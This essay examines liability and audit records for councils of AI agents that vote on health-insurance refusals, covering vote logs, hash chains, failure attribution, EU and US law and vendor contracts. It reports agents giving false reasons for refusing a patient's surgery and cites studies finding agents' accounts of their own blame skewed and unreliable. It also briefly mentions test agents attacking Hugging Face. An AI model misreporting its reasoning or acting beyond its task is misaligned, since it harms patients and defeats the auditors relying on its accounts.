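| Votes and reasons | Each agent's vote and the reason it gave | How close the decision was, and whether the reasons fit the file |
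| Combining rule | The panels, the thresholds and what each panel passes up | Whether another rule would have changed the result |
| Overrides | Who could have changed the result, how long she spent on the file and what she did | Whether a person really checked it |
| Design choices | Who chose the members and thresholds, when, on what evidence and from which alternatives | Who should answer for the council |

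A product name isn't enough for the second field, because a developer may update a model and keep the name. The record also needs to include the full instructions. Ferguson claimed that reviews of the records had shown AI systems doing as they were told, but reviewers could show that only if someone had kept the instructions.

Software can fill in most of these fields, but a person has to write the last one because managers choose models in meetings and emails. A firm has more reason to leave out this entry than any other. Writing it takes little work, since the insurer needs only one entry for each change of configuration and every case can then refer to it by number.

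*Auditable Agents* (2026) describes a similar gap among agents. If one agent delegates a task to another, which then calls an outside service, the log may show the second agent's call but not that the first agent started the task. The same gap exists at the level of the firm when an insurer logs nine votes but not who picked the voters.

### One refused treatment

Suppose a patient needs spinal surgery, and the insurer's guidelines require her to try physiotherapy first. The council refuses, with the same split as in the disputed refusal discussed earlier. A short log might look like this:

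| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Case 48213 | Request for spinal surgery, 9 March, file of 31 pages |
| Configuration 7 | Nine agents in three panels, with exact model versions and instructions attached |
| Panel A | Refuse, refuse, approve. Reason for both refusals: no physiotherapy on file |
| Panel B | Refuse, refuse, approve. Reason for both refusals: no physiotherapy on file |
| Panel C | Approve, approve, approve. Reason: physiotherapy completed, page 27 |
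| Rule | Each panel reports yes or no, and the majority of panels decides |
| Result | Refusal, two panels to one |
| Override | None, no reviewer assigned |
| Approval of configuration 7 | Head of claims, 12 January. Four sets of models tried on old files. Chose the set with the most refusals. No test of accuracy |

An investigator could establish four things from this in an afternoon. Five of the nine agents voted to approve, so a direct count would have approved the surgery. Page 27 contains the physiotherapist's report, so four agents gave a false reason. Nobody was assigned to catch the mistake before the patient got her answer. The head of claims chose these models for their refusal rates without checking their accuracy.

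The investigator couldn't infer that overlooking page 27 caused the four refusals. A language model generates its stated reason the same way it generates the rest of its answer, and that reason may not reflect what determined the vote. The log also can't show whether the surgery would have helped, which is a question for a doctor, or whether the refusal made the patient worse. It doesn't show what the head of claims was thinking either. She may have assumed that all four sets were equally accurate.

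To find the cause, the investigator would have to run the agents again. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that nobody can tell a cause from a coincidence from a finished transcript alone. They propose restoring the agent to its earlier state, changing only the suspected cause and letting it continue. In this case, the investigator could move the physiotherapist's report to page 1 and give the file to each of the four agents a hundred times. If they refuse 80 percent of the time with the original file and 10 percent with the rearranged one, the report's position is probably the cause.

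Restoring the original state can be difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved a test environment at 24 points and then restored it several times from each. The restored copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points, or at 20 when tools failed more often. The saved copies had left out the system's place in its sequence of random numbers, and saving that as well removed the differences. An investigator who checked only that her copies agreed would have wrongly concluded that they matched the original run. If the insurer rents its models over the internet, an exact replay may be impossible, and she would have to compare how often the agents refuse over many runs.

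Anyone with the log of votes can work out what the result would have been if a vote had been different, so the counting rule is the easiest part of a council to investigate.

### How can anyone tell that the log is unaltered?

The insurer writes the log, so it could also rewrite it. Chained hashes make this easier to detect. A hash function turns any text into a short code. Changing a single letter produces a completely different code, and nobody has a practical way to find a second text with the same code as the first. In a chained log, the code for each entry covers both its own text and the code before it:

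code 48 = H(entry 48, code 47)

If a manager changes one vote in entry 48, the entry no longer matches its code. If she replaces that code, entry 49 no longer matches, because its code depended on the old one. She has to recalculate every later code to hide the change.

A computer can do that almost instantly, so a chain that never leaves the insurer proves very little. It becomes useful when an outsider holds a recent code. If the insurer sends its latest code to a regulator every hour, the manager can secretly rewrite only the entries added since the last code sent. The regulator receives a few dozen characters an hour and no medical information.

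*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) proposes a more elaborate version for groups of AI agents and robots. Each agent signs its messages with its own digital key, and the machine's vendor, the operator, the insurer and the regulator all hold the same summary code. If someone destroys part of the record, the system widens the range of possible responsibility it reports for each party, so deleting evidence doesn't fully clear anyone.

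These guarantees assume that nobody steals a key and that the agents influence one another only through the recorded channel. That channel doesn't capture a conversation in which a manager asks a supplier for a council that refuses more often. A hash chain also can't detect an entry that was false when it was written. If the software writes "reviewed by a doctor" whenever a doctor clicks through a batch, as Cigna's doctors did, the chain will preserve that entry unchanged.

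### What does European law require?

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, notice substantial changes and monitor the system in use. Under Article 19, the provider, meaning the firm that puts the system on the market, must keep any logs it controls for at least six months. Article 26 requires the same of the deployer.

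None of these articles mentions votes. The Act gives a detailed minimum list of what to log only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. Those logs must cover the times of use, the database searched, the inputs that led to a match and the people who verified the result. Firms that build other systems have to decide which events to log. A log of only a council's final verdicts would probably not meet the Act's requirements, because it would show little about where the risks come from, but the wording is open to interpretation.

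Six months is also too short for a patient who learns a year later that she needed the surgery after all. The words "under its control" leave a gap, because the developer of a rented model may hold records that neither the insurer nor the firm that built the council can get.

The Act is in force, but its logging duties don't apply yet, contrary to Du and Chen's description. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the 2026 amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring. For AI built into products covered by EU safety laws, the date is 2 August 2028.

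They might not apply to the insurer's council even then. Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, and decisions about healthcare benefits made by or on behalf of public authorities. A private insurer's refusal of one treatment doesn't clearly belong to either category. This is strange, because a wrong refusal can do a patient far more harm than a wrong premium.

A technical standard could supply some of the missing detail. In 2025, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC put a draft standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, to their national members. It describes common capabilities for recording events and a way to organise the information. Following an ISO standard doesn't by itself give a firm a legal presumption that it complies with the AI Act, because the European Commission must first cite a European standard in the EU's Official Journal.

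### Can a log show which agent caused a failure?

Researchers call this failure attribution. Someone, usually another AI model, reads the log of a failed run and names the agent and the step responsible. The usual test is Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs in which people marked the decisive mistake. *Audit Without Verification* (Arslan, 2026) recounts that the best method at the time named the right agent in 53.5 percent of cases and the right step in only 14.2 percent.

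Methods improved a lot in 2026. *DeFA* (2026) maps which steps relied on which earlier ones, then traces errors along those links. On the same benchmark, it named the right agent 72.3 percent of the time and the right step 52.7 percent of the time. Stronger models also do fairly well without special methods. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was simply asked, and it named the right agent in 67 percent of the shorter logs and 82 percent of the longer ones. The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because there were only 28 longer logs, judging by the percentages, and the model found the right step in just 36 percent of them. In November, *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) reported the best step accuracy among the methods it compared, while processing much less text.

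| Logs | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Natural failures, best method of 2025 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Natural failures, *DeFA* | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Planted errors, agents that debate | 59.2% | 56.6% |
| Planted errors, a mixture of systems, *DeFA* | 85.4% | 80.3% |

The planted errors come from *Who&When Pro*, a 2026 benchmark that replays a successful run up to some point and then inserts a mistake. This method produced 12,326 failed runs in which the location of the mistake is known, but it also makes the mistakes easier to find. In *ReCast*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a system that located 91 percent of planted errors after learning from similar ones. On the two parts of the original benchmark, whose errors were not planted, it located 45 and 33 percent.

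The length of the log also matters. In the longest natural logs, with 33 to 130 steps, *DeFA* found the right step only 17.2 percent of the time. The insurer's council has an advantage because its log is short, with only nine votes.

*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) reports the results for agents that debate, the setup closest to a council. Even there, the method identified the wrong agent about four times in ten. An insurer that used it to discipline suppliers would often punish the wrong one.

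There is also a deeper problem that better methods won't solve. *Who&When* requires identifying one decisive mistake, but *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that natural failures often have several reasonable explanations. A wrong refusal by the insurer's council always involves at least four wrong votes, two in each of two panels. In case 48213, four agents made the same mistake about the same page, so it makes little sense to blame just one of them. Du and Chen avoid this problem by assigning degrees of responsibility, based on Chockler and Halpern's definition.

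Tracing errors is easier when agents work in sequence and someone knows the right answer. Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, studied a planner that proposes an answer, an executor that works on it and a critic that revises it. He compared each stage's answer with the correct one. The error began with the executor if only the planner was right, and with the planner if all three were wrong. As planners on a set of exam questions, GPT-4o introduced errors in 40 percent of cases and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 7 percent.

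This kind of tracing cost about two to three times as much as using a single model. It also requires the right answer, which the insurer doesn't have when it decides. But the insurer could use it on the old files it uses to test its council's accuracy, and learn how often each agent errs and which agents err together. That would help future patients more than deciding who was to blame for one refusal.

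### Do agents give a reliable account of themselves?

In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) give a reason for caution about simply asking the agents who was responsible. They paired 800 agents in a game where each chose how far to venture for food. Going further brought a larger reward and a higher risk of meeting a predator. The pair ended up halfway between the two choices, and each agent then divided the credit or blame between itself and its partner.

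The researchers compared the agents with 764 people who had played the same game. Both groups claimed somewhat more credit for successes than blame for failures. People who gave more weight to their partner's outcome showed less of this bias. Among the agents, that relationship disappeared once the researchers accounted for how far apart the two partners' choices were. An agent's statement about its share of the blame was therefore a poor guide to how it had made its choices.

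All of these agents ran on one model, Llama 3.3, and the pairs averaged their choices instead of voting, so the insurer's agents might not be equally unreliable. But the result does mean that the insurer should test its agents' accounts before treating them as evidence.

Unreliable accounts can also mislead whoever reads them. Arslan simulated a supply chain of six agents, planted a defect at one step and had every agent file a report, which could name a suspected origin. In 95 percent of cases, an AI auditor that read the reports picked a suspect the agents had named. When no agent had named the true origin, the auditor found it in 4.1 percent of cases by reading the reports and in 60.3 percent of the same cases by reading the original documents.

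Deleting the line with the suspected origin raised the auditor's accuracy from 4.1 to 45.2 percent. But when an agent had named the true origin, deleting the line lowered accuracy from 70.5 to 55.7 percent. Whether to hide the agents' suspicions therefore depends on how often they are right.

Some evidence supports asking agents to assess themselves. In *POIROT* (2026), agents in a simulated trading system described their own and their peers' behaviour before voting on which component had failed. This raised one model's accuracy from 37 to 67 percent, but made no significant difference where a model already did well from the log alone.

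An investigator should probably read the patient's file and the votes before the agents' explanations. The explanations are most useful where she can check them. For example, she can see from the file that "No physiotherapy on file" is false, whether or not it was the real reason for the vote.

### Why do company directors put their dissent in writing?

Boards of directors have a related problem with members who keep quiet and later deny that they agreed. Many American states base their company law on the Model Business Corporation Act, and section 8.24 of that Act treats a director who is present when the board takes a decision as having assented to it. She can avoid this in three ways:

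- object, at the start or promptly on arriving, to holding the meeting or doing business at it;
- have her dissent or abstention entered in the minutes;
- give written notice of it before the meeting ends or immediately afterwards.

A director who voted in favour can't use the last two to change her position later.

Without the rule, a director could say nothing while the board approved an unlawful payment to shareholders, then claim she had doubts only if the payment caused trouble. Under the Model Act, a director who votes for such a payment or assents to it may have to repay the company the part that exceeded the lawful amount, if she also failed to meet the Act's standard of conduct. So a director with doubts has a good reason to raise them while her colleagues can still change their minds.

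It also puts every member of a majority on record as having assented, even if no single director could have changed the result. Its weakness is that dissenting doesn't block the decision. A director can protect herself with one line in the minutes and then do nothing more about a decision she believes is harmful.

The same presumption would give an AI agent no incentive, because the agent has no money to repay and no reputation to protect. The presumption wouldn't produce new information either, because the software already records every vote, while a director can sit through a meeting without revealing what she thinks. The insurer could instruct its agents to write a dissent whenever they are outvoted, but they would risk nothing by doing so, and their dissents wouldn't show conviction as a director's can. A lack of dissent wouldn't be reassuring either, since agents with a shared weakness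 can all make the same mistake.

The rule would make more sense for the people who approve the council. Suppose a committee at the insurer had adopted configuration 7. Unless the log contained her objection, each member present would count as having agreed to choose, without a test of accuracy, the models that refused most often. The insurer could apply the same rule each month when the committee sees how many patients have won their appeals, so that the record would also name the members who agreed to leave the settings unchanged.

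### Who holds the log, and who is missing from it?

An obvious weakness of such a record is that the firm under investigation holds it. Hashes help against later changes, but not against a firm that records too little or refuses to hand the log over. Obtaining the log may then take a court order. A detailed log can also hurt the firm that keeps it. The entry for 12 January would be strong evidence for a patient's lawyer, and a careless firm would have no such entry. Firms will therefore be reluctant to keep good records unless a missing log counts against them at least as heavily as a damaging one.

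The log also raises a serious privacy concern because it contains medical files. The insurer can instead keep each file in a separate, protected store and log only a hash of the file combined with a random number, which prevents anyone from discovering the contents by testing likely guesses. The hash still proves which file the agents received, as long as the insurer keeps the file.

It could also separate names from votes. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese identity system that ties each AI agent to a verified person or organisation without revealing that owner to the businesses the agent deals with. One government agency knows the owner's identity and another knows which agent it belongs to, so tracing the owner requires both. The designers admit that a state able to compel both agencies can defeat the separation. An insurer that employed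 both record-keepers could do so even more easily, so at least one of them should be independent.

He and colleagues also point out that one can see everything an anonymous actor does and still have no one to sue. The vote log has the same limitation even when no one is hiding, because a full history of nine agents' votes doesn't identify anyone who can compensate a patient.

A record of the votes may even help the council's designers escape notice. Jin and colleagues say they consider only models' actions as possible causes of a failure. This is sensible for engineers who want to fix an agent, but it means their method can never trace a failure to a manager. Other approaches are broader. The tests in *POIROT* included human mistakes and faulty hardware, and Du and Chen count a supervisor's failure to order a halt as a possible cause.

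Suppose the insurer announces that an agent in Panel A misread page 27 and that it has replaced the agent. The announcement would be true and precise, and an unaltered log would support it. It would also divert attention from configuration 7, much as a department head can shift blame onto her committee. Replacing one agent would have changed this result, because every refusing vote was pivotal, but it would leave the other three agents in place to misread the next file.

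A better investigation would also identify which settings could have prevented the refusal. In case 48213, a direct count of the votes would have prevented it, and so would a rule that seven agents must agree to refuse. A doctor who read page 27 could also have stopped it. The head of claims could have chosen any of these on 12 January.

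## Can liability be fixed before any harm occurs?

If the patient in case 48213 lost the use of a leg because her surgery came too late, she needs money for care, and an argument about the council's settings and nine votes could delay that money for years. Lawmakers can avoid most of that argument by deciding who pays before the council starts work. If the law makes the insurer pay for every wrongful refusal, her compensation doesn't depend on how the agents voted or how many panels there were.

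### Strict, vicarious, and joint and several liability

Lawyers use several rules to fix liability in advance, and each removes a different obstacle for the patient.

Under *strict liability*, an injured person doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless, but she usually still has to prove other things, such as that a product was defective and that the defect harmed her.

*Vicarious liability* makes one party pay for another's wrong. A delivery company pays for a crash its driver carelessly caused, even if it trained him perfectly. It's less clear how this applies to software, because a program can't commit a legal wrong. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) argue that courts can attribute an AI agent's conduct to the people behind it through existing doctrines, including this one. In *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), the law firm Dickinson Wright points out that a leading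 summary of American agency law instead treats a program as an instrument of whoever uses it.

The insurer could be liable under either view, but the patient would have to prove different things. If the council is a tool, she has to show that the insurer was careless in choosing or using it. If the insurer is responsible for its agents as it would be for employees, she only has to show that a doctor who overlooked page 27 would have been careless. The insurer couldn't then avoid liability by proving that it had tested the council well.

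*Joint and several liability* matters when more than one firm is liable. Suppose the patient's losses are $400,000, and a jury assigns 60 percent of the fault to the insurer, 30 percent to the firm that built the council and 10 percent to a model developer. Under this rule, she can collect the full $400,000 from the insurer, which then has to recover $160,000 from the other two. If each firm owed only its own share and the builder had gone bankrupt, she would be left $120,000 short.

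### California's ban on blaming the AI

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI from arguing in their defence that it autonomously caused the alleged harm. The law covers the model developers, the council's builder and the insurer, and a defence that "the council decided" would be very close to the one it forbids.

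The ban is mostly preventive, since the California Senate Rules Committee's analysis of *AB 316* (2025) found no defendant who had won with this defence. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, worried that courts might read the bill as excluding any evidence about an AI system, including evidence that someone else was at fault. The final text addresses this by letting defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of "any other person or entity".

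Those exceptions still let the insurer blame the firm that built the council, though it can't blame the council itself. *Acting with AI* (2026) argues that systems of agents create a "long, branching, partially opaque causal chain" that courts will struggle to follow, and a defendant can exploit that difficulty without claiming that the AI acted alone.

The patient who lost the use of her leg could sue her insurer in California, where members can sue a health plan whose carelessness in refusing necessary care causes them substantial harm. AB 316 stops the insurer from blaming the council, and SB 1120, which forbids software from refusing care on grounds of medical necessity, should help her show carelessness. But she would still have to prove that earlier surgery would probably have saved her leg. The insurer may also argue that the fault lies with the builder's software or with a model that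 its developer changed without notice.

Blaming the builder could even reduce what she receives. California applies joint and several liability to economic losses such as medical bills, but in negligence cases each defendant pays only its own share of the compensation for pain and suffering. If $150,000 of her $400,000 in damages is for pain and suffering and the insurer bears 60 percent of the fault, it owes her $250,000 plus $90,000. She must collect the remaining $60,000 from the other firms.

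Now suppose that she borrowed $60,000, had the surgery on time and recovered. Her loss is purely financial, and her claim against the insurer is simpler. The insurer promised to pay for covered treatment and didn't. A firm that breaks a contract generally owes compensation whether or not it was careless, so she mainly has to prove that her policy covered the surgery. The ban in AB 316 isn't limited to physical injury, so it should apply here too. Her claims against the builder and the model developers are weaker, because she has no contract with them and courts are usually reluctant to award compensation for purely financial losses caused by a stranger's carelessness.

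Many Americans can't use most of this. When a private employer provides the health cover, federal law generally blocks state-law claims for harm caused by a refusal to cover treatment, as the US Supreme Court held in *Aetna Health v. Davila* (2004). The patient can sue for the cost of the treatment but usually not for an injury that results, such as the loss of a leg. AB 316 doesn't help a patient who has no claim for the injury, because it only removes a defence.

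### The EU's rules for defective software

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) instead makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, and it counts software as a product. It covers products that firms put on the market or into service after 8 December 2026. (The EU corrected the date by a day in May 2026, and some guides still give the old one.) A council already running before then generally stays under the 1985 rules, which lawmakers wrote with physical goods in mind.

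According to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026), cloud software also counts as a product, and the makers of AI systems count as manufacturers. Free open-source software that nobody supplies commercially is exempt, but a firm that builds it into a commercial product can still be liable for the result. Using free models therefore wouldn't protect the council's builder.

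A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires. The patient has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but several rules make this easier:

- If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the firm to disclose relevant evidence it holds, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the firm doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
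- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
- Once she has proved a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, she may only need to show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

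The firm can try to rebut any of these presumptions, but they still give a firm with a damaging vote log a reason to produce it, because hiding it could lose the case. They have less effect on a firm that never kept a log, since it has nothing to disclose. The patient has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable. The EU's AI Act, where its logging rules apply, requires firms to keep logs for only six months, so a firm could lawfully delete its vote log long before she sues.

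The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property and the loss of data, unless they were used only for professional purposes. Financial losses count only if they result from one of these kinds of damage. The patient who lost the use of her leg could therefore claim for lost wages and future care, but the one who borrowed money and recovered could claim nothing. She would have to rely on her insurance contract, which the directive does not affect.

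Even the injured patient faces two difficulties. A court might see the refusal as a payment decision made as part of a service, and doubt that people expect "safety" from it at all. The directive also may not cover the insurer. An insurer that assembled its own council would be strictly liable for defects, because a firm that develops a product for its own use is a manufacturer. An insurer that bought the same council would be strictly liable only if it had substantially modified it. Choosing among settings that the builder offered probably wouldn't count, since the builder would have foreseen it.

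| | Injury after a refusal | Financial loss only |
|---|---|---|
| California | The insurer is liable if it was careless and this caused the injury | The insurer is liable if it broke the insurance contract |
| EU, insurer built the council | The insurer is strictly liable if the council was defective | The directive doesn't apply, but the insurance contract does |
| EU, insurer bought the council | The builder is strictly liable if the council was defective; national law applies to the insurer | The directive doesn't apply, but the insurance contract does |

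The difference between building and buying is hard to justify, because the managers who picked the models for their refusal rates made the same choice in both cases. The European Commission's proposed companion law, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped by making it easier to sue firms that used AI carelessly, including deployers, through disclosure and a presumption that the carelessness had led to the AI's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

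### When the models come from several vendors

Buying models from several companies is supposed to make a council more reliable. It also gives each company someone else to blame.

Suppose all nine agents refuse a treatment, and three developers' models run three agents each. Lawyers often ask whether the harm would have happened *but for* a defendant's contribution. Removing any one developer's three votes would still leave six refusals, so each developer can truthfully say that its models made no difference. Some courts relax the test when each of several causes would have been enough on its own, but here no single developer's votes would have been enough if the other six agents had approved the treatment.

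They can also blame the builder or the insurer. If the law required the patient to work out who is responsible, she would be worse off with a careful-looking council of nine than with a single bad model.

The EU directive handles this well. The builder of the whole product is liable for defective components that it integrated, so the patient can sue it without working out whose model failed. A model developer is also liable if its component made the council defective, and the patient may then recover full compensation from either firm. The builder cannot use bad behaviour by the insurer's managers as a reason to pay her less. The firms can divide the cost between themselves afterwards.

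The developers have one good defence, which is that the maker of a component isn't liable if the defect came from the design of the larger product or from instructions given by that product's manufacturer. If four agents missed page 27 because the builder's software had cut off the last pages of the file, the developers should win. If the models had the whole file and still missed page 27, the developers will find it harder to blame the builder's design. The builder might plead that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but the published research on shared errors would undercut that.

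### How contracts move the loss to customers

Even if a law names who pays the patient, firms can agree by contract on who bears the cost in the end. The firm with the most bargaining power usually writes that contract.

The May 2025 version of OpenAI's standard agreement for business customers makes the customer "solely responsible" for how it uses the models' output and for checking that the output is accurate enough. The customer must also cover OpenAI against claims from outsiders over applications the customer builds. The agreement limits what either side can owe the other to the amount the customer paid in the previous twelve months, but the limit doesn't apply to the promise to cover claims or to exceptions such as gross negligence.

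If the insurer assembled its council on such terms and paid OpenAI $200,000 a year, it would bear most of a $3 million judgment, whichever company the patients sued. If they won the $3 million from the insurer, it could sue OpenAI for supplying a bad model, but would normally recover at most $200,000. If they won it from OpenAI instead, OpenAI could ask the insurer for the full amount.

Anthropic's terms have a similar limit, according to *Limitation of Liability Cap*, a page on ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms. For beta services, Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* limit its liability to $1,000 or a year's fees, whichever is less. ConductAtlas also reproduces a clause requiring customers to cover Anthropic against claims over uses that break its usage policy. *Be Nice To Claude* (2026), by the intellectual property firm Marks & Clerk, notes that the policy has required human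 oversight of high-impact decisions since 12 November 2026. Hindustan Times' *AI has feelings?* reports that in health, law and finance, a person must have the authority to review and change the model's recommendations. An insurer that ran Anthropic's models in a council with no doctor would probably break the policy, and might then have to pay Anthropic's costs if a patient sued the company.

Other companies go about as far. Meta's commercial terms, which took effect on 30 October 2026, make customers bear all the risks of its AI features. National Law Review's *Meta's New Commercial Terms* points out that the customer has the least insight into how the model behaves. Firms that sell agents built on other companies' models often promise little about them, arguing that they don't own the models. Mondaq's *Agentic AI Supply Risk* replies that a supplier normally answers for the subcontractors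 it picks, and that blanket disclaimers leave the customer with an "accountability gap".

These terms have some merit. A model developer serves thousands of businesses and can't know that one of them will let the output bind patients, but the insurer that does so knows it. If a court has to decide who bears the loss, the firm that chose the use is a sensible choice. But only the developer can fix a weakness in the model itself, and it has less financial reason to do so if it can pass on nearly every loss.

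These contracts don't bind the patient, who didn't sign them. The EU directive explicitly bars contracts from limiting what a liable firm owes an injured person. The contracts hurt her only indirectly, when they leave the loss with a firm that can't afford it.

### British self-driving cars

Britain has come closer to naming the responsible party in advance. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car can be authorised to drive itself only if an "authorised self-driving entity", typically its manufacturer or software developer, takes responsibility for how it drives. That company must be of good repute and have the money to meet its obligations. The person in the driver's seat is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself. The government plans to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

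Under an older law from 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, its motor insurer pays the victim and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. The victim gets paid before anyone has settled whether a sensor, a map or an update caused the crash. The policy group interface says these laws generally shift responsibility from drivers to manufacturers and developers as vehicles become more autonomous. It proposes sorting AI agents by autonomy in a similar way.

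This is almost the reverse of the American rule that makes a pilot "directly responsible" for an aircraft whose computer has just handed back control. But under the British law, a person can still lose her immunity if the car asks her to take over and she doesn't do so in time. Whether she becomes a moral crumple zone depends on how much warning she gets.

A similar law for councils could require the insurer to register as the responsible entity before any vote binds a patient, prove that it can pay, and protect its front-line worker from blame for the result. Wrongful refusals are harder to detect than car crashes, because a patient may never learn that she was wrongly refused treatment. The law would therefore need to make the insurer look for its own errors. For instance, it could require the insurer to have doctors review a random sample of refusals and to pay the patients who were wrongly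 refused.

### Dogs, wolves and unforeseeable agents

In the Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026), the law lecturer Jordi Weinstock suggests basing liability for AI agents on how domesticated or dangerous they are, treating them as Pomeranians, pit bulls, foxes or wolves. Similarly, English common law once held the keeper of a wild animal strictly liable for the harm it did, but the owner of a tame one was liable only if he knew that particular animal was dangerous.

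Basing liability on what a firm knows fits the insurer's case. A council might seem harmless at first, but once patients keep winning appeals over the same treatment, the insurer knows that it does harm. Sorting councils into dangerous and harmless categories works less well, because the danger comes largely from what a firm lets the agents do. Nine agents that are harmless when they advise a doctor become dangerous when their votes bind patients. It would be better to classify councils by their use than by their software.

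Singapore has considered strict liability and negligence but has not chosen between them. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) reports the discussions of more than twenty lawyers, academics and officials, most of whom thought existing contract and negligence law could handle many cases. They were less sure about cases where an agent causes harm in a way nobody foresaw, even though every firm involved took sensible precautions. The victim might then get nothing under negligence law. Strict liability would spare the victim a dispute over who should pay what share, but the group feared "unscoped liability and moral hazards".

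The first fear seems manageable for a health insurer, whose patients and treatments are known in advance. The second is more serious. A developer that knows the insurer will always pay has less reason to be careful, so the insurer should be able to recover money from a developer whose model was at fault.

### Bills and proposals in Britain and America

On 8 October 2026 the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform in England and Wales, proposed extending Britain's strict product liability to software and AI. In *Product liability*, it also proposed presuming a defect in some cases where proof is exceptionally difficult. The consultation runs until 14 January 2027, and the Commission expects to publish its final report in late 2027, so British law won't change soon.

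In the United States, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the bill would make firms liable if they knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes damage by hacking. Developers would be liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and didn't take reasonable precautions. The bill wouldn't help the insurer's patients, because wrongly refusing an operation isn't hacking.

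The incident behind the debate shows why fixed liability is attractive. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that agents it was testing had attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. About 700 agents carried out the attack, according to an investigation that Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes. If the law makes the company that ran the agents pay, nobody needs to work out each agent's share of the blame.

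Congress had not passed the bill by 9 November, when Dickinson Wright wrote about it. Its prospects are uncertain. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley as at odds with much of his party and the White House. The AI LEAD Act, an earlier bill from Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin, would matter more for councils. It would let people bring product liability claims in federal court when an AI system harms them, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*.

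### Would firms stop using councils?

Critics of strict liability worry that it would discourage firms from using AI even where AI is safer, and they have a point if the rule applies only to AI. Suppose 8 percent of human reviewers' refusals are wrong, compared with 5 percent of the council's, and each wrong refusal costs a patient $5,000. Mistakes then cost patients an average of $400 per refusal with human reviewers and $250 with the council. If the insurer must pay for all of the council's mistakes but only for human mistakes caused by carelessness, and one in ten human mistakes is careless, it would pay an average of $40 per refusal with human reviewers and $250 with the council. The insurer would therefore keep the human reviewers, and patients would suffer more wrong refusals.

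The answer is to apply the same rule to every refusal, whether humans or the council made it. The insurer would then pay $400 for the humans' mistakes or $250 for the council's, so it would have good reason to choose the council. If a $50 check by a doctor caught all of the council's mistakes, the insurer would have good reason to pay for that too.

These figures assume that every wronged patient files a claim. In general, according to Lawfare, a company may skip a precaution that costs more than the liability claims it would prevent. If only 5 percent of wronged patients sued, the share that Cigna expected to appeal, the council's mistakes would cost the insurer $12.50 per refusal instead of $250, and paying $50 for the doctor would no longer save it money. Strict liability may well deter firms too little rather than too much, at least where victims don't know they were wronged.

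### What if the firm can't pay?

A start-up that builds councils may have as little money to compensate patients as a council registered as a legal person would. If the insurer bought the council and the directive doesn't apply to it, patients who can't prove a claim against anyone else may receive little compensation.

If one liable firm can't pay, joint and several liability helps victims only if another can. The EU directive allows member states to set up compensation schemes for victims of insolvent firms, preferably without public money, but doesn't require them to. Britain's approach to cars is safer, because the responsible company has to show before anyone gets hurt that it can pay. For the council, the simplest solution is to make the health insurer liable alongside the builder, since regulators already require insurers to hold capital against claims.

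Sometimes it may be impossible to identify a firm to hold liable. An article summarised in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) tests five legal doctrines, including negligence and strict liability, and argues that all of them fail when nobody can identify the agent's developer or deployer. GenLayer's network could come close to this if the operators behind a harmful judgment were anonymous. Naming a responsible party in advance would then require a rule about who may take part. For example, the rule could bar businesses from enforcing a network's judgment unless an identifiable company has agreed to pay for the network's errors.

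### Can anyone insure a council?

Firms usually insure against large liabilities, and *Untangling AI Liability* (Abraham and Sharkey, 2026) argues that the insurance available should influence how much liability the law imposes. Councils complicate this because they share models.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1 percent chance of a serious council failure in a given year. If the failures are independent, the insurer can expect about ten liability claims a year, will rarely see more than twenty, and can set its premiums accordingly. If all the companies rely on models with the same weakness, the average is still ten a year, but that could mean ninety-nine years with no claims and one year with 1,000. Premiums set to cover ten claims a year would not cover that one year. Real councils fall somewhere between these extremes.

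Governments have already fixed liability in advance for nuclear accidents. Under international conventions, the operator of a plant is strictly liable for an accident, must carry insurance and usually owes no more than a fixed limit. The limit makes the risk insurable, but victims of a very large accident may not recover everything unless the state pays the rest.

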